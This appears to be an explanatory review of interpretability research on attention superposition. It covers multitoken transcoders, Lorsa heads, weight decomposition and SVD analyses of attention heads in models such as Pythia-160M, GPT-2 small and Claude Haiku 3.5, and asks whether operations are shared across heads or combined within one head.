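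The right answer is known in this setting, so a wrong guess about the task cannot explain an odd-looking head. How often language models spread an operation over several heads, or combine several operations in one head, is a separate question.

### Restricting each feature to one head

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported preliminary results from several attempts to find out how often this happens in real language models. Their main tool, the multitoken transcoder, is a model trained to reproduce an attention layer's output using many simple features. Each feature detects something at an earlier position, moves this information to a later position, and writes it there in a fixed direction. It moves the information using its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns.

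Researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on layers of an 18-layer transformer, then trained a restricted version in which each feature could use only one head's attention pattern. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

Jermyn and colleagues considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition. Part of the gap could arise simply because a feature that can mix patterns is more flexible, whether or not the original heads share operations. For example, some unrestricted features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single softmax pattern can do. The experiment compared two replacement models and did not ablate the original heads.

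The induction features mostly relied on heads already known to be induction heads, and several of these features often used nearly the same combination of heads. So the transcoder can recover known groups of heads without being given them in advance.

Operations may also be spread over layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a vector as a combination of a few learned features, on the value vectors from two layers with clear induction heads. One autoencoder trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. This is consistent with the two layers sharing information, but doesn't necessarily mean they share an operation.

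By the end of this work, the team was more confident that models have attention superposition across both heads and layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected this but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear from studying a few heads together. Heads that cooperate on a complex task don't qualify if each is interpretable alone.

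### Thousands of one-dimensional heads

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a method by He and colleagues, learns new attention patterns, whereas multitoken transcoders keep the original ones. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, each writing in only one direction, and trains them to reproduce the layer's output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 of them are active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads of each layer, and 128 are active at a time.

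To see where a Lorsa head comes from, the researchers decomposed its output into contributions from the original heads in that layer. They then counted how many original heads it takes to account for more than 90% of the output. In Pythia-160M the answers were:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | about a half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

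The proportions showed no clear trend from layer to layer. The paper's main text gives the share spread over several heads as about 25%, but the proportions in the appendix imply about half. The 25% figure matches the share that needs three or more heads, which may explain the discrepancy.

One Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you". Its output divides almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. He and colleagues used path patching to measure the two heads' contributions to induction in general, and got 4.00 for head 5.0 and 0.62 for head 5.7. By these measurements, 5.0 is the main head for induction in general, but it shares induction for "you" with 5.7.

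These shares come from projecting one set of outputs onto another, so they are not causal effects. The researchers used path patching to find the Lorsa heads that matter for particular tasks, but that shows what a Lorsa head does in the replacement, which leaves about 11% of the variance in the original output unexplained.

The Lorsa heads are also not fully independent, because groups of them share QK circuits. Only the heads' outputs are one-dimensional. Reducing the dimension of the QK circuits below that of the original heads made the reconstruction much worse, so He and colleagues kept the circuits at full size and shared them. In Pythia-160M, 64 Lorsa heads share each QK circuit, which leaves 96 separate circuits per layer. Apart from its sparsity, such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head. The shared circuits still differ from those of the original model, and fixing the QK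 weights at the original values raised the unexplained variance from about 11% to 12.4%.

Dividing attention into smaller units also increases the number of operations counted. For the prompt "36+62=", six Lorsa heads in Llama move the two numbers to the final position, three for each. Of the three that attend to 36, one is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, and the model needs all three heads to identify it. Fetching the first number would ordinarily count as one operation, but it counts as three if each Lorsa head is treated as a separate operation.

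### Decomposing the weights

Instead of training a replacement, Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the model's own weights. They studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For the query weights of head $h$, this gives

$$W_Q^h = \sum_c u_c^h\, v_c^{\top}$$

Piece $c$ reads the same direction $v_c$ from the residual stream for every head and adds $u_c^h$ to the query of head $h$. A piece belongs to a single head only if $u_c^h$ is zero for all other heads.

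The method trains the pieces so that the model needs few of them on any given input. The rest must be removable in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage. Ablation is therefore part of how the decomposition is trained, unlike in one based only on reconstructing activations.

In the second layer (numbered 1), the model uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, most of which have some weight in every head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this "only indirect evidence" of distributed computation, since a weight can be present in a head without mattering there.

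Their evidence is better for attention to recent tokens. Head 1 in this layer is a typical previous-token head, with around 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several of its neighbours also attend to recent tokens. In several heads, the largest query piece and the largest key piece interact most strongly over short distances. Ablating that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query piece made no visible difference.

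This shows that the attention patterns of several heads depend on the same piece, but not that the heads do the same thing with the information they read. They seem to read largely different information from the attended positions, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this lets the layer carry forward more information than one head could. The heads share an operation if it is defined as "attend to the previous token", but perform several operations with a common QK mechanism if the definition also includes what they copy.

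The ablation also affects more than attention to the previous token, because the same query piece is active on 96.7% of tokens and, together with another key piece, directs attention to punctuation and line breaks. The researchers therefore ran a second test, subtracting only the interaction between the two largest pieces from the attention scores. Attention to recent tokens disappeared again, which links the effect to this pair.

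One operation in the layer is mostly confined to a single head. One query piece is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key piece is active on the word "it". Together they make the verb attend back to "it". Their interaction is strong in head 3, weak in head 5 and almost absent in the other heads.

### Several functions inside head 9.6

Singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of one-dimensional maps along orthogonal directions, ordered by size. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied it to the MLPs and to the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small. For each direction, they trained a mask between 0 and 1 that set how much of it to keep. For OV and MLP directions, they replaced whatever the mask removed with activations from a corrupted sentence.

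On indirect object identification (IOI), about 9% of the directions were enough to stay fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.21, though accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. Heads in the known circuit had high mask values on several directions, while other heads had values near zero. So the operations seem to occupy a small part of each head.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined three directions in head 9.6, one of the name movers.

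- Direction 7 separates names from actions. Its activation averages +3.52 on names and −4.44 on words such as "went" and "gave".
- Direction 28 has high values on names, and often higher ones on the first mention. For "Kevin", the value was 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.
- Direction 1 has a very high value on the first token of the text and almost none elsewhere. Other heads, including the name mover 10.0, have a similar direction.

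The study interprets these directions as independent computations within one head. But it reports where each direction is active, and acknowledges that each one's causal role remains unclear. The masks test the causal effect of only the whole set of retained directions. Directions 7 and 28 both distinguish names from other words, so they could be two parts of the single operation "find a name and copy it".

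Singular value decomposition would also split up a head that did only one thing. A head that copies any name has to write in many directions because the names have different output vectors, and the decomposition always returns orthogonal directions. Finding several directions in a head therefore doesn't establish that it has several functions. The tenth or so of directions that survive masking are better evidence, because they are at least linked to the model's output.

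Ahmad and colleagues did intervene on individual directions in another task, where GPT-2 small has to predict "he" or "she". Changing the strength of certain directions reversed the model's prediction every time, but these were not the directions found in head 9.6.

### A head with three behaviours, and one with perhaps one

Luger and colleagues describe a more convincing case in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified a head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the second token of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1".

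The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and they account for most of the examples the researchers examined. The researchers are fairly confident that the head has several functions, but they treat the clusters as a way to form hypotheses. A direct test, which nobody had yet run on this head, would replace it with three heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether they reproduce its output.

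Varying the input showed that the head attends strongly between the two parts of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999 in the same way. The clusters had not revealed this cutoff.

A head can have several functions without superposition. An MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell which one occurred. A head can write its behaviours in different directions, so later layers can distinguish them using that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues don't know whether their head does this or also shares its behaviours with other heads.

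The researchers reached the opposite conclusion about a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. Their best guess is that it performs one general operation, even though it is also active in dialogue and sentiment classification. Its OV circuit always copies content from the attended position, and its key weights map different "this is the relevant content" features close together. But the researchers checked only a handful of examples and could not yet describe the operation precisely enough to test it.

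### Induction over learned features

Whether a head belongs to a group can also depend on the units researchers use to describe its input. The usual induction score counts only exact matches between tokens, but Luger and colleagues found heads in the middle layers that match more loosely, for instance across languages, between antonyms, or between "aunt" and "uncle".

One of these heads works on rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so this isn't induction on tokens.

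To explain the match, the researchers wrote the attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the attended position. They took the features from a dictionary of 10 million learned from the model's activations. The largest term paired a feature for the "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The loose matching happened entirely in the QK circuit, and the OV circuit then copied the line break as in ordinary induction.

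A count based on features would include this head, but one based on repeated random tokens would not. The attribution shows which features contribute to the score in this model, but not how much worse the model would predict line breaks without the head.

Another head shows why token-level patterns can look like noise. In one text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written Zambia-related features. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with each of 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27. The researchers had already found that the head tends to connect places that don't belong together. In 185 sentences that described five cities as all being in one country when one was not, it attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. These changes to the input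 causally test where the head attends, but they don't establish what its attention contributes to the model's answer.

### Counting by direction

If the unit is a direction, the question is whether one head or several write each direction. Suppose head A adds 4 to the logit of a man's name and head B adds 4 to the logit of a woman's name. Head A alone then carries the operation "copy a man's name" and head B alone carries "copy a woman's name", but they share the broader operation "copy a name".

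Whether heads seem to share an operation also depends on the directions used to measure their outputs. Let the direction $e_1$ stand for men's names and $e_2$ for women's names. One head writes 4 units along $e_1$ and none along $e_2$, and the other does the reverse. Measured along the direction between them, $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the same outputs are about 2.8 units each, so the two heads seem to share that direction equally.

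A method's findings therefore depend partly on which directions it uses. Singular value decomposition takes directions from the weights of one head at a time, so it can find several functions in a head but cannot show by itself that two heads share one. Lorsa takes directions from the output of a whole layer and favours those that make few units active at once. This can reveal sharing, but as Luger and colleagues point out, it also splits an operation that involves many directions, such as copying, into many small ones. Conversely, a head has limited rank, so an operation with more directions than one head can write has to involve several heads.

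Researchers can test a proposed direction the same way they test a proposed group of heads. In Pythia-160M, they could remove the "you" direction from the output of head 5.0 alone, from head 5.7 alone, and from both, and measure the logit of "you" each time. If removing it from both heads lowers the logit by the same amount as removing it from 5.0 alone, and removing it from 5.7 alone has no effect, then head 5.0 alone carries the operation, even though the decomposition assigned half of it to each head.
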